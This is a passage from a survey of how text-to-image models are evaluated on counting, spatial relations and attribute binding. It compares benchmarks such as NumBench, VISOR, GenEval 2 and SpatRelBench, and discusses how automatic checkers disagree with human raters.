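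| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

GPT-6 Astra writes a web page whose code draws the scene, instead of generating the picture with an image model. This makes it easier to place exactly 23 dice, though the pictures are less attractive. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's strict score, but this depended on the rewriter. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for the task, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1. GPT-5.6 Sol helped most on prompts that require hidden calculation, where it could solve the problem before the image model started. The strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on these prompts, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and 3D prompts.

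The researchers looked for prompts at the limit of what models can do, so these low scores don't mean that the best image models usually fail at ordinary requests. Many of the prompts also test arithmetic or world knowledge as much as faithfulness. The benchmark drops prompts when its marking fails, so each system's score covers a slightly different set of prompts. The results are most useful for showing progress on hard prompts. OpenAI's strict score nearly tripled from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5, which came out in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

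User votes produce yet another ranking. GPT-Image-2 took first place on the Image Arena leaderboard, 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that lead would win about 80% of direct comparisons. Yet GPT-Image-2 scores slightly lower than Nano Banana 2 on GenOlympiad. Wu and colleagues call vote-based leaderboards the de facto gold standard for overall comparison, but warn that the mix of prompts users submit can hide systematic weaknesses.

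*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four systems on the 48 hardest of about 7,000 long descriptions of real photographs. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. The top two scored far above the others, but 48 prompts are too few to tell which of those two is better. The scores also include penalties for distorted objects, and they depend on two closed models. One wrote the criteria after seeing each image, and the other, a Gemini model from the same company as the top-scoring system, judged the images against those criteria.

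OpenAI later released GPT-Image-2.6 on November 4 (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). GenOlympiad does not cover it, and there appear to be no published GenEval 2 results for it yet.

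## Counting

A counting prompt specifies an exact number of objects. GenEval's prompts specify only two to four objects and GenEval 2's at most seven, and the best image models now usually get such numbers right. Above about ten objects, most images contain the wrong number, so a score has to measure how far the count is from the number in the prompt, and whether that number had any effect on the image.

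### Three ways to score a count

**Exact match** is the share of images that contain exactly the requested number of objects.

**Relative error** is the difference between the number of objects drawn and the number requested, divided by the number requested. If a prompt requests 20 objects and the image contains 15, the relative error is 0.25.

**Order** measures whether asking for more objects produces more of them. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) generates two images of the same object from the same starting noise, changing only the number in the prompt. Among pairs whose images contain different numbers of objects, order is the share in which the prompt with the larger number produced more. It is 1 if the larger number always produces more objects and about 0.5 if the number has no effect.

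Exact match and relative error can both mislead when prompts ask for more than ten objects. Suppose the prompts ask for 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, and one model draws 16 every time. Its relative errors are 4/12, 0, 4/20, 9/25 and 14/30, which average 0.27. Yue and Vance compare this model with a loose estimator, a hypothetical model that multiplies each requested number by a random factor. When the prompt asks for 20 objects, about two thirds of the time a tight version draws between 15 and 27 and a looser version draws between 13 and 31.

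| Imaginary model | Exact match | Mean relative error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always draws 16 | 20% | 0.27 | Undefined, since all pairs tie |
| Tighter estimator | 7% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Looser estimator | 5% | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The order values are for requests from 12 to 25 and allow for human counting errors. The model that ignores the prompt beats the looser estimator on both usual scores. Its 20% exact-match score comes entirely from the request for 16, so exact match also depends on which numbers a benchmark includes.

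A model that always draws half the requested number would still get a perfect Order score of 1. Order measures whether the number drawn rises with the number requested, but not whether the result is usable.

### Small counts

In 2024, text-to-image models struggled to produce even small numbers of objects correctly. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) introduced GeckoNum, a benchmark of 1,386 prompts. The prompts in its main task specify an exact number of objects, from one to ten. Five people counted the objects in each image without seeing the prompt, and their most common answer became the image's count.

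OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was the most accurate of twelve models, generating the exact number of objects 45.2% of the time. On the simplest prompts, its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from one object to two, another 9 from two to three, and another 23 from three to four. Two months later, Google's report *Imagen 3* (2024) put the model of that name 12 points ahead of DALL·E 3 on the same kind of task.

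Wording also affected accuracy. Ten of the twelve models did better when the prompt used "three" instead of "3", and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. Prompts with two or three kinds of object were harder on average than prompts with one. A model with a general concept of "three" would be less sensitive to such changes, so Kajić and colleagues concluded that the models had only rudimentary numerical skills.

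The best open models have improved a lot since then. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts for two to four phones, chairs or traffic lights, and for three to six parts of a single object, such as the drawers of a dresser or the leaflets of a clover. People passed 92% of the images from Qwen-Image-2512, 71% from Z-Image and 67% from FLUX.2-dev.

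These figures measure slightly more than counting, because raters also failed images in which objects were malformed or impossible to count. FLUX.2-dev often put several signal heads on one pole when asked for separate traffic lights, and raters rejected 84% of its traffic-light images for such reasons. Those rejections account for about 13 of the 33 points it lost.

Results also vary widely with the number of objects requested. When people counted the objects in images from Yue and Vance, Qwen-Image had drawn the exact number in 100% of images for two objects, 94% for four and six, and 50% for eight. FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller model, averaged 59% across the same four requests, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium averaged 36%. Each Qwen-Image figure comes from only 16 images, so one image changes it by about six points.

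For closed models, published results by count are older. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pictures for teaching arithmetic. A picture for "6 + 7 = 13" might need six red apples and seven green ones, and it passes only if both groups have the right number. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 did best, but only 27% of its images had every group right. The prompts used quantities up to 20, and accuracy fell fastest at the low end of that range. Several of the stronger models got about 50% of images fully right with one to five objects, but only 20% to 25% with six to ten.

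GPT-Image-2.5 does much better than GPT-Image-1 on GenOlympiad, so GPT-Image-1 no longer represents closed models well, but there appear to be no comparable counting results for OpenAI's newer models. The task is easy for ordinary software. In the arithmetic study, a program that received each picture's specification and placed ready-made icons to match got 98.3% of the quantities right.

### NumBench: counts from 1 to 100

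*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest counting benchmark, with 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 kinds of object. Every number from 1 to 100 appears equally often. Half of the prompts ask for one kind of object and half for two. Some also specify a layout, such as a grid.

The researchers tested nine systems. Two open models (SDXL and FLUX.2-dev) and two specialised methods (CountGen and Bounded Attention) generated four images for every prompt. The researchers tested the five commercial systems on a subset of 3,200 prompts.

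NumBench's main score combines three object detectors. It rescales each detector's confidence values, discards detections below a threshold, and adds up the remaining confidences instead of counting each detection as 1. The threshold is 0.7 for requests of up to three objects and falls to 0.3 for ten or more, because detectors are less confident in crowded scenes. If n is the requested number and n̂ is the average of the three sums, the score for a prompt with one kind of object is:

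Score = max(0, 1 − |n̂ − n| / n)

Adding up confidences can rank a wrong image above a correct one. Suppose a prompt asks for two cups and every detector finds each cup with a confidence of 0.75. An image with two cups has n̂ = 1.5 and scores 0.75, while an image with three cups has n̂ = 2.25 and scores 0.875. The benchmark is therefore better at showing broad trends than at judging single images.

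The trend is steep. These are the scores for prompts with one kind of object:

| System | 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.081 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.311 | 0.129 |

CountGen, the best of the four, falls from 0.692 to 0.129. If its errors are all undercounts, a score of 0.129 corresponds to about 11 detected objects when the prompt asks for 88. A model that always drew 16 objects would score about 0.18 in the highest range if the detectors counted perfectly. The low scores therefore can't show whether CountGen still responds to the requested number in that range.

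Wadhwa and colleagues also scored the images by counting every detection with a confidence of at least 0.5 as one object. CountGen's score still fell from 0.722 to 0.160, so adding up confidences doesn't explain the drop. But both scores depend on detectors that miss small and crowded objects.

People also found the large crowds hard to count. Three annotators recorded counts for 14,400 of the images. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.82 for requests of 1 to 25 and 0.33 for requests of 76 to 100. Over the same ranges, the correlation between the detectors' counts and the annotators' fell from above 0.80 to about 0.40. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore treat results for requests above 50 as a stress test.

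The prompts also make the averages lower than ordinary requests would. Half of the prompts ask for two or three flaws, such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped". Objects that are merged as instructed will be hard to count.

The best commercial system scored below 0.75 on requests for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100. These results are less useful for judging current systems because the researchers collected the images between January 2025 and July 2026, and the OpenAI images date from January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E 3.

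### Does the number still matter above ten?

Yue and Vance tested five open models in November 2026 with prompts such as "a photo of twelve cribs". Image generation is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so they could change the number and leave everything else the same. They compared the effect of changing the number with the effects of other changes, such as using new noise or writing "12" instead of "twelve".

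Paid workers counted 3,088 of the images by clicking on each object, without seeing the requested number. Two people counted each image, and a third did so if they disagreed. The comparison of the models covers 16 kinds of object:

| Model | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Median count for 12 | Median count for 25 | Exact, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.90 | 0.47 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.80 | 0.57 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 4% |
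| SDXL | 0.89 | 0.65 | 14 | 18 | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 0.89 | 0.73 | 12 | 20 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.99 | 0.78 | 12 | 16 | 21% |

For all five models, the number of objects drawn tracks the number requested when that number is small. This stops soon after ten for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image track the number up to 25 about as well as a rough estimate would. SDXL falls in between, though it tracked the number up to 30 on another set of objects, chosen because a detector could recognise them easily. The range therefore depends on the object as well as the model.

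Exact match does not show this difference. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has an exact match in 4% of images, close to the loose estimator's 5% to 7%, but its order is much lower. The margins of error are wide because there are only 16 kinds of object and one starting noise for each. Qwen-Image's order of 0.78 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.90.

Qwen-Image's 21% also needs careful interpretation, because the model may tend to produce 12 objects. It produced the exact number in 63% of images when 12 were requested, compared with 50% for eight, 25% for 16 and none for 30. Its median count was 12 for requests of both 12 and 16. Ten of its 17 exact images for requests above ten were complete grids, and 12 objects fit neatly into a grid.

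In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing the number in the prompt, for numbers above ten, kept most of the image's layout but changed the object count about as much as entirely new noise did, and in no consistent direction. Yue and Vance then kept the coarse structure of the noise and replaced only its details finer than an eighth of the image. The layout again stayed mostly the same, but the count changed about two thirds as much as it did with a new number. The coarse noise therefore largely determines where objects go, but its finer details affect how many appear.

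The same model can draw large numbers of objects when given a layout. Yue and Vance cut an object out of one of the model's own images, arranged copies in a grid, added heavy noise and had the model finish the picture. People found the requested count in 59% of these images, compared with 4% when the number was only in the prompt. Describing the grid in words, as in "arranged in three rows of four", didn't help much, and a detector found the requested count in at most 7% of those images. Rewriting prompts is therefore unlikely to make this model accurate at large counts unless the system also plans a layout.

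Images generated from layouts scored lower on PickScore, the preference scorer. InstanceAssemble, a model designed to take boxes as input, got 68% of counts exactly right, slightly better than the noisy grid.

### How automatic counters go wrong

Detectors miss a larger share of objects in more crowded images, which can reverse a comparison of counts. Suppose one image shows 12 cups and another shows 20. If a detector finds 80% of the cups in the first and 40% in the second, it reports about 10 and 8, so the image with more cups gets the lower count.

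People counted more objects in FLUX.2 [klein]'s images when the prompt specified 25 than when it specified 12, but Grounding DINO, one of NumBench's three detectors, counted fewer. For Qwen-Image, the order score over requests from 12 to 30 was 0.70 with people's counts and 0.47 with Grounding DINO's. A researcher who used only that detector would conclude that Qwen-Image ignores large numbers.

Crowding is part of the problem. Yue and Vance also made clean test images by pasting a known number of objects into a grid. On one set, Grounding DINO counted correctly in 85% of the images with 12 objects, but only 40% of those with 30. The newer detector SAM 3 fell only from 90% to 83%. However, SAM 3 found none of the requested objects in 39% of the images FLUX.2 [klein] generated from prompts for 12 to 30 objects, so good results on clean images don't guarantee good results on generated ones.

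A detector built for counting can do well on simpler pictures. Wang and colleagues used one called CountGD on their arithmetic pictures, and agreement between its verdicts and human ones on 216 images had a kappa of 0.96.

Small counts cause different mistakes, because the judge also has to decide what qualifies as an object. Li and colleagues trained a detector on examples of phones, chairs and traffic lights. Its overall pass rate was only 4.6 points above people's because large errors cancelled out: it was 17.5 points too low for phones, 10.8 too low for chairs and 42.2 too high for traffic lights. The kappa between its verdicts and people's was 0.016, barely better than chance.

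VLM judges can also narrow the gap between two image models or reverse their ranking. People passed Qwen-Image-2512's images 25 percentage points more often than FLUX.2-dev's. Li and colleagues tried 20 combinations of VLM and instructions, and all of them reduced this gap, by 7.5 to 25 points. In a smaller test with one VLM, all four sets of instructions ranked FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image, while people ranked it below. The judges often accepted images of traffic lights that people had rejected. People's own ranking of those two models also changes if the traffic-light images are left out.

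Stronger closed VLMs still miscount. Among clover images that people considered countable, GPT-5.5 counted the leaflets correctly in 60% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 57%. Crowding can't explain the errors, because the leaflet counts don't go above six.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each possible number can also make a judge look better than it is. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 97% of questions such as "are there exactly four?", but it accepted the right number and rejected all the others for only 90% of images.

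### Why image models miscount

**Collisions.** Wadhwa and colleagues propose a simple model in which an image has room for M separate objects. The generator places n objects in these M regions at random, and any that land in the same region merge into one. Each pair of objects has a 1/M chance of colliding, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected shortfall is approximately:

n(n − 1) / (2M)

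With 10 objects and 100 regions, the shortfall is 90/200, or 0.45 objects. With 20 objects it is 380/200, or 1.9, so doubling the number of requested objects makes the shortfall about four times as large. The chance of no collisions falls from 63% to 13%. The formula is accurate only when n is much smaller than M, because three objects in one region count as three collisions even though only two objects disappear.

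If the generator avoids occupied regions half the time, the expected shortfall is about half as large. This fits NumBench's results, where grid prompts scored 0.45 on average, random arrangements 0.32 and ordinary scenes 0.31. Grids may also help the detectors, however, since separate objects are easier to find.

Collisions can only make objects disappear, so they can't explain extra objects, the wrong kind of object, or a model drawing the same number every time. All twelve models in GeckoNum tended to draw too many objects, so collisions can't be the main cause of errors at small counts.

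Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main cause for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium either. Yue and Vance added "seen from far away" to the prompts, which roughly halved the area of each object, but the number of objects still didn't clearly follow the number requested. They also fine-tuned the model on images with shuffled number labels. It then typically drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so it could fit more objects than requested but didn't match the count to the prompt.

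Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* that particular starting noises tend to produce particular counts, whatever number is in the prompt. When they built a suitable layout into the noise, exact count matches rose from 20.0% to 85.3% on simple synthetic pictures of up to 50 objects. But Yue and Vance found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same noise preserved the layout but not the count. Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on synthetic pictures, which may explain the difference.

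**Training data.** Captions mention small numbers much more often than large ones, and Stable Diffusion 3 is better at the numbers that are more common in LAION-2B, a large set of captioned web images. An obvious explanation for counting errors is therefore that some numbers are rare in the training data. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training small diffusion models from scratch on computer-generated scenes of one to ten spheres. In some training sets every number was equally common, and in others small numbers dominated.

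The balance between numbers mattered less than the size of the training set and the complexity of the scenes. With 2,000 images, the models memorised the examples and counted almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000 images, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn a general rule from. It recovered with 100,000. Placing the spheres in a fixed pattern of cells raised accuracy at every size. This suggests much of the difficulty comes from the many ways to arrange the same number of objects.

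Jeong and colleagues gave their models the number as a direct code instead of as text, and never asked for more than ten objects. Their results therefore don't rule out rarity as a cause of counting errors at larger numbers, which real captions rarely mention.

Zhao and colleagues found that more training data didn't make models reliable at drawing large numbers of objects. They fine-tuned three models with 2.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 to 500,000 synthetic pictures of 1 to 50 objects. Exact matches stayed below 23% in every case, and neither larger models nor more pictures helped consistently.

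How bad the counting looks depends on the score used. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures reduced FLUX.1-dev's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, even though few of its counts were exact. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in diffusion models themselves. That goes further than the experiment supports, because they trained only small add-on weights for 10,000 steps, and training a full model might give different results.

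Fine-tuning can make a model worse at counting. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 image-text pairs, and its counting accuracy fell while its training loss kept improving. The same method raised its accuracy on spatial relations. A lower training loss doesn't guarantee better counting, so developers need to measure counting accuracy separately during training.

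## Spatial relations

A spatial relation is harder to check than an object or a colour, because it depends on two objects and sometimes on the viewpoint. Image models also get relations wrong more often. Kamath and colleagues had people check GenEval 2 images against each element of the prompt, and found that Qwen-Image had drawn 99.1% of the requested objects but only 60.2% of the requested relations.

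### What each relation needs from a checker

| Relation | What a checker can measure | A case that misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right, above, below | Centres of the two boxes | A suitcase under a table |
| In front of, behind | Estimated distance from the camera | An object with a hole in the middle |
| Near, far | Distance between the boxes | Objects close together in the picture but far apart in depth |
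| In, on | Overlap of the boxes, then a VLM's judgement | A spoon in front of a cup instead of inside it |
| Facing | Estimated angle of the object | A vase, which has no front |

T2I-CompBench++ checks depth by comparing each object's average distance from the camera. *REVISION* (2024) uses a simpler check, comparing the estimated depth at each object's centre. This can fail for a doughnut facing the camera, because the depth measured at its centre is that of whatever is behind the hole.

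Containment is the hardest relation to reduce to bounding boxes. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks whether text is on the right object by measuring the fraction of the text's box that lies inside the object's box. This works for flat text, but a lamp standing on a table and a lamp hanging just above it can have almost the same boxes. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the boxes and other measurements, such as depth and orientation, to a VLM that reasons about the relation step by step.

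### Three rules for "left of"

Benchmarks define even a simple relation like "left of" differently. VISOR, an older benchmark, requires only that the first object's centre is further left. GenEval requires it to be further left by a margin of 10% of the two objects' combined widths. T2I-CompBench requires the horizontal distance between the centres to exceed the vertical distance, and the bounding boxes to overlap very little.

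Suppose a picture is 1,000 pixels square, with positions measured from the top left corner. The cup is 100 pixels wide and the vase is 150, so GenEval's margin is 25 pixels. With two cups, a checker would need to apply the rule to each, and the table uses the cup nearer the vase.

| Image | Centre of cup's box | Centre of vase's box | VISOR | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on a table | (250, 600) | (600, 550) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
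| Cup on the floor, vase on a shelf | (400, 850) | (600, 350) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Vase with a long branch reaching left over the cup | (420, 600) | (400, 500) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The cup is to the left of the vase in all three images. T2I-CompBench rejects the second because the centres are 200 pixels apart horizontally but 500 vertically. In the third, the vase itself starts 525 pixels from the left edge, well to the right of the cup. But if the detector includes the branch in the vase's box, the box stretches from 125 to 675 pixels, and its centre is to the left of the cup's.

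### VISOR

Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) introduced VISOR in *Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* to distinguish images that put objects in the wrong places from images that leave out an object, so that there is no spatial relation to judge.

Their prompts cover all 3,160 pairs of the 80 COCO objects. Each pair appears in eight prompts, using left, right, above and below with the objects in either order, which gives 25,280 prompts. Each model generates four images per prompt, and a detector finds the objects. The benchmark then reports three main figures:

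- **Object accuracy** is the share of images that contain both objects.
- **VISOR** is the share that contain both objects in the right relation.
- **Conditional VISOR** is the share with the right relation among images that contain both objects.

VISOR is the product of the other two. These are results for four of the eight systems that Gokhale and colleagues tested:

| Model | Object accuracy | VISOR | Conditional VISOR |
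|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 3.4% | 2.0% | 59.1% |
| CogView2 | 18.5% | 12.2% | 65.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 63.2% |
| DALL-E 2 | 63.9% | 37.9% | 59.3% |

DALL-E 2 had the highest VISOR score because it drew both objects far more often than the other systems. When both objects appeared, though, it placed them correctly less often than CogView2. All eight systems scored between 59% and 66% on this conditional measure, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random placement.

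*Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset* (2024) calls the conditional score the most informative of the three for comparing systems that differ in how well they generate objects. However, the score covers a different set of images for each model, which weakens the comparison. GLIDE's score covers only the 3.4% of its images that contained both objects, and these were probably the easier pairs.

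VISOR also reports how many of the four images for each prompt are correct. DALL-E 2 got at least one right for 73.6% of prompts and all four right for 7.5%. If every image had the same 37.9% chance of success, these figures would be about 85% and 2%, so some prompts must have been much easier than others.

Gokhale and colleagues also tested whether older metrics are sensitive to spatial relations by reversing the relation in each prompt (for example, changing left to right). On DALL-E 2's images, the average CLIPScore was 0.84, and the reversal lowered it by only 0.002. The reversal should lower VISOR by about 0.12, since 37.9% of the images satisfied the original relation and another 26.0% contained both objects in the reversed relation. The paper lists a fall of 0.55, which is impossible because VISOR was only 0.38 before the reversal.

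Researchers still use VISOR, for example in *InfSplign* (2025), but its distinction between missing and misplaced objects matters less for two-object prompts now that the best models rarely omit an object.

### Results since 2025

The human ratings for GenEval 2 show steady progress. They cover six relations: left, right, on top of, under, in front of and behind.

| Image model | Objects correct | Relations correct |
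|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1% | 11.7% |
| SDXL | 74.1% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6% | 39.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 37.0% |
| Bagel | 92.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 70.2% |

Many of these prompts also specify counts, colours and materials, so models probably do better when asked only to place one object beside another. GenEval's position category tests these simpler requests. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports position scores of 0.76 for Qwen-Image, 0.75 for GPT Image 1 and 0.85 for its own model.

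GenEval position scores need careful interpretation because prompt rewriting can target the checker. *Lens* (2026) gives its rewriter the benchmark's metadata, which specifies the required objects and relations, and tells it to follow the metadata if it differs from the prompt. *Lens* also tells the rewriter that GenEval checks relations with bounding boxes, and instructs it to write a prompt that GenEval can easily verify. Published scores for the same model can also differ widely. FLUX.1-dev gets 0.22 in *Nucleus-Image* but 0.67 in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, and different treatment of the prompts is one possible reason.

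*Stitch* (Bader, Pach and colleagues, 2025) introduces PosEval, which tests whether good results on two objects extend to harder prompts. PosEval keeps GenEval's objects, relations and detector, and adds five tasks with 100 prompts each. One task uses three objects with two relations, and another uses four objects with four relations. A third defines one relation by reference to another, as in "a cat on the same side of the bench as the dog". The fourth gives each object a colour, and the fifth negates the relation.

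| Image model | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects | Relative relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Bagel | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| BLIP3-o | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Some decline is inevitable, because an image passes only if every relation is right. If BLIP3-o got each relation right 87% of the time, independently, it would pass about 76% of the three-object prompts, but it passed only 15%. Bader and colleagues suggest that some models have overfitted to familiar tasks. Missing objects may also contribute, since an image fails if it lacks any of them.

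*Everything in Its Place* (2026) finds a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions instead of boxes. It tested 23 models on 1,230 dense prompts, with ten questions each. The models did well on basic object composition but were less accurate on relative position and on occlusion, where one object partly hides another.

### Orientation and depth

Zhou and colleagues published SpatRelBench in March 2026. It has about 2,000 entries and covers arrangements of several objects, the direction an object faces, 3D relations and the placement of text. To score orientation, a specialised model estimates the object's angle, which must be within a set tolerance of the angle in the prompt.

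| Image model | GenEval position | Complex relations | Orientation | 3D relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| The same, trained with SpatialReward | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The researchers used SpatialReward, their own automatic scorer, as a training signal. The trained model came close to a perfect score in GenEval's position category but still failed about three quarters of the orientation tests. Some of its gains on SpatRelBench may come from learning to produce images that the detectors mark as correct, since the scorer and the benchmark rely on similar tools.

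The low scores may partly reflect errors by those tools. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium slightly outscores Qwen-Image on 3D relations here, but people judging GenEval 2 images scored Qwen-Image 20 points higher on relations than the larger version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. The different prompts could explain this, but the detectors may also handle images from newer models badly, as GenEval's detector does.

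### Agreement with people on position

In the original GenEval study, the box rule matched human judgments of position slightly more often than those judgments matched each other, though people agreed less about position than about any other category.

Newer evidence is much less favourable. In the SANEval study, Pramanik and colleagues had four people rate 100 images for spatial prompts. SANEval's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.262 with the average rating, compared with 0.050 for GenEval and 0.034 for T2I-CompBench++. With only 100 images, SANEval's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.44, and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. The raters agreed closely, as they did in the study as a whole, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83.

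Detecting the objects seems to be a large part of the difficulty in scoring spatial relations. When Pramanik and colleagues removed the synonyms that help SANEval's detector, its average spatial score fell from 0.40 to 0.10, a steeper drop than for counting or attributes. Checking a relation requires both objects' boxes, so an image gets no credit if the detector misses either one. On spatial prompts, people gave the six generators summary scores from 0.78 to 0.94, while SANEval's ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. Both ranked Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 last, but SANEval ranked Seedream 3.0 first and people ranked it fourth.

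Zhou and colleagues compared five scorers with human verdicts on 500 SpatRelBench images. SpatialReward had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and matched 79% of the verdicts, while CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.42 and matched 68%. CLIPScore's 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because a scorer that marked every image wrong would also match many verdicts if most of the images were wrong. The study reports only combined results for all relations, so it doesn't show how reliable the orientation check is.

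Human verdicts also depend on the instructions. Kamath and colleagues told raters that an object could be "above" another either in 3D space or in the flat picture. In one of their examples, an overhead photograph passes for the prompt "a couch below a cup" because the couch is below the cup in 3D space, even though the two bounding boxes might have nearly the same centre. They asked raters to use their best judgement in borderline cases, such as a train that could be above a table or to its right.

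### Why image models misplace objects

One explanation for spatial errors is that captions in the training data rarely or only vaguely describe positions. *CoMPaSS* (2024) trained models on object pairs filtered for clear spatial relations, such as objects of similar size with little overlap. This improved accuracy on prompts with two objects and on prompts with three, which were not in the training data.

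The rarity of a spatial relation in the training data seems to matter less on its own. Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models on scenes of two spheres, with ten possible directions from one sphere to the other. The models placed the spheres correctly more than 90% of the time, even when some directions were much rarer than others.

Text encoders that lose word order could also be responsible, since "a cup left of a vase" and "a vase left of a cup" contain the same words. Gokhale and colleagues found that models gave inconsistent results for prompts with the same meaning, such as "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat". PosEval provides more recent evidence that language is part of the problem. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on its three-object task and 0.10 on its relative-relation task, which has more complicated wording, although both tasks involve three objects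 and two relations.

Models also do much better when another system works out the layout. In Stitch, a method from Bader and colleagues, a language model assigns each object a box. The image model starts each object inside its box, then finishes the whole picture without that constraint. This raised Qwen-Image's score on four objects from 0.21 to 0.61. The image model can therefore draw many arrangements that it fails to work out from the prompt. Part of the gain may come because separate boxes also make the objects easier for the detector to find.

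Text encoders can't be the whole explanation, because the models Jeong and colleagues trained received directions as codes instead of words and still had trouble with combinations missing from their training images. For example, those images might include red spheres, and spheres in every direction, but no red sphere in one particular direction. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell more sharply for directions than for counts or colours. When the models got a count wrong, they were usually off by one, but their direction errors followed no clear pattern.

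This supports a third explanation, that models have trouble with unusual pairings. Gokhale and colleagues likewise found that models handled relations better for objects that often appear together. Benchmarks that combine objects at random, such as GenEval 2, therefore probably underestimate how well models place objects in ordinary scenes.

None of these experiments covers the newest closed models. GPT-Image-2.5 did worse on GenOlympiad's spatial prompts when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them. So a stronger language model doesn't always help with layout when it can only describe the scene in words. GPT-Image-2.5 appears to have no human-judged scores on simple relations.

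## Attribute binding

The prompt "a blue cup" hardly tests attribute binding, because there is only one object to colour. With "a blue cup and a red vase", a model can draw both objects and use both colours but put the colours on the wrong objects.

### Four errors that look alike

An image model can fail to bind "blue" to the cups and "red" to the vase in at least four ways. The table compares these failures with the correct image, A.

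| Result | What the image shows | Anything blue? Anything red? | What colour are the cups? The vase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (image A) | Blue cups, red vase | Yes, yes | Blue, red |
| Swapped (image B) | Red cups, blue vase | Yes, yes | Red, blue |
| Spread | Blue cups, blue vase | Yes, no | Blue, blue |
| Dropped | Blue cups, clear glass vase | Yes, no | Blue, clear |
| Fused | One blue and red vessel, part cup and part vase | Yes, yes | No separate objects to ask about |

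Checking only for "blue" and "red" gives A and B the same result. To detect the swap, the checker has to ask about the object by name, as in "Is the vase red?", or crop the image to the vase first. The answer to that yes/no question is "no" for both a spread colour and a dropped one, so distinguishing them takes an open question, such as "What colour is the vase?"

Generated images often mix these errors. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) gave the open image model Sana the prompt "a blue banana and a green vase". It produced a yellow banana and a blue vase, so the blue moved to the vase, the green disappeared and the banana kept its usual colour.

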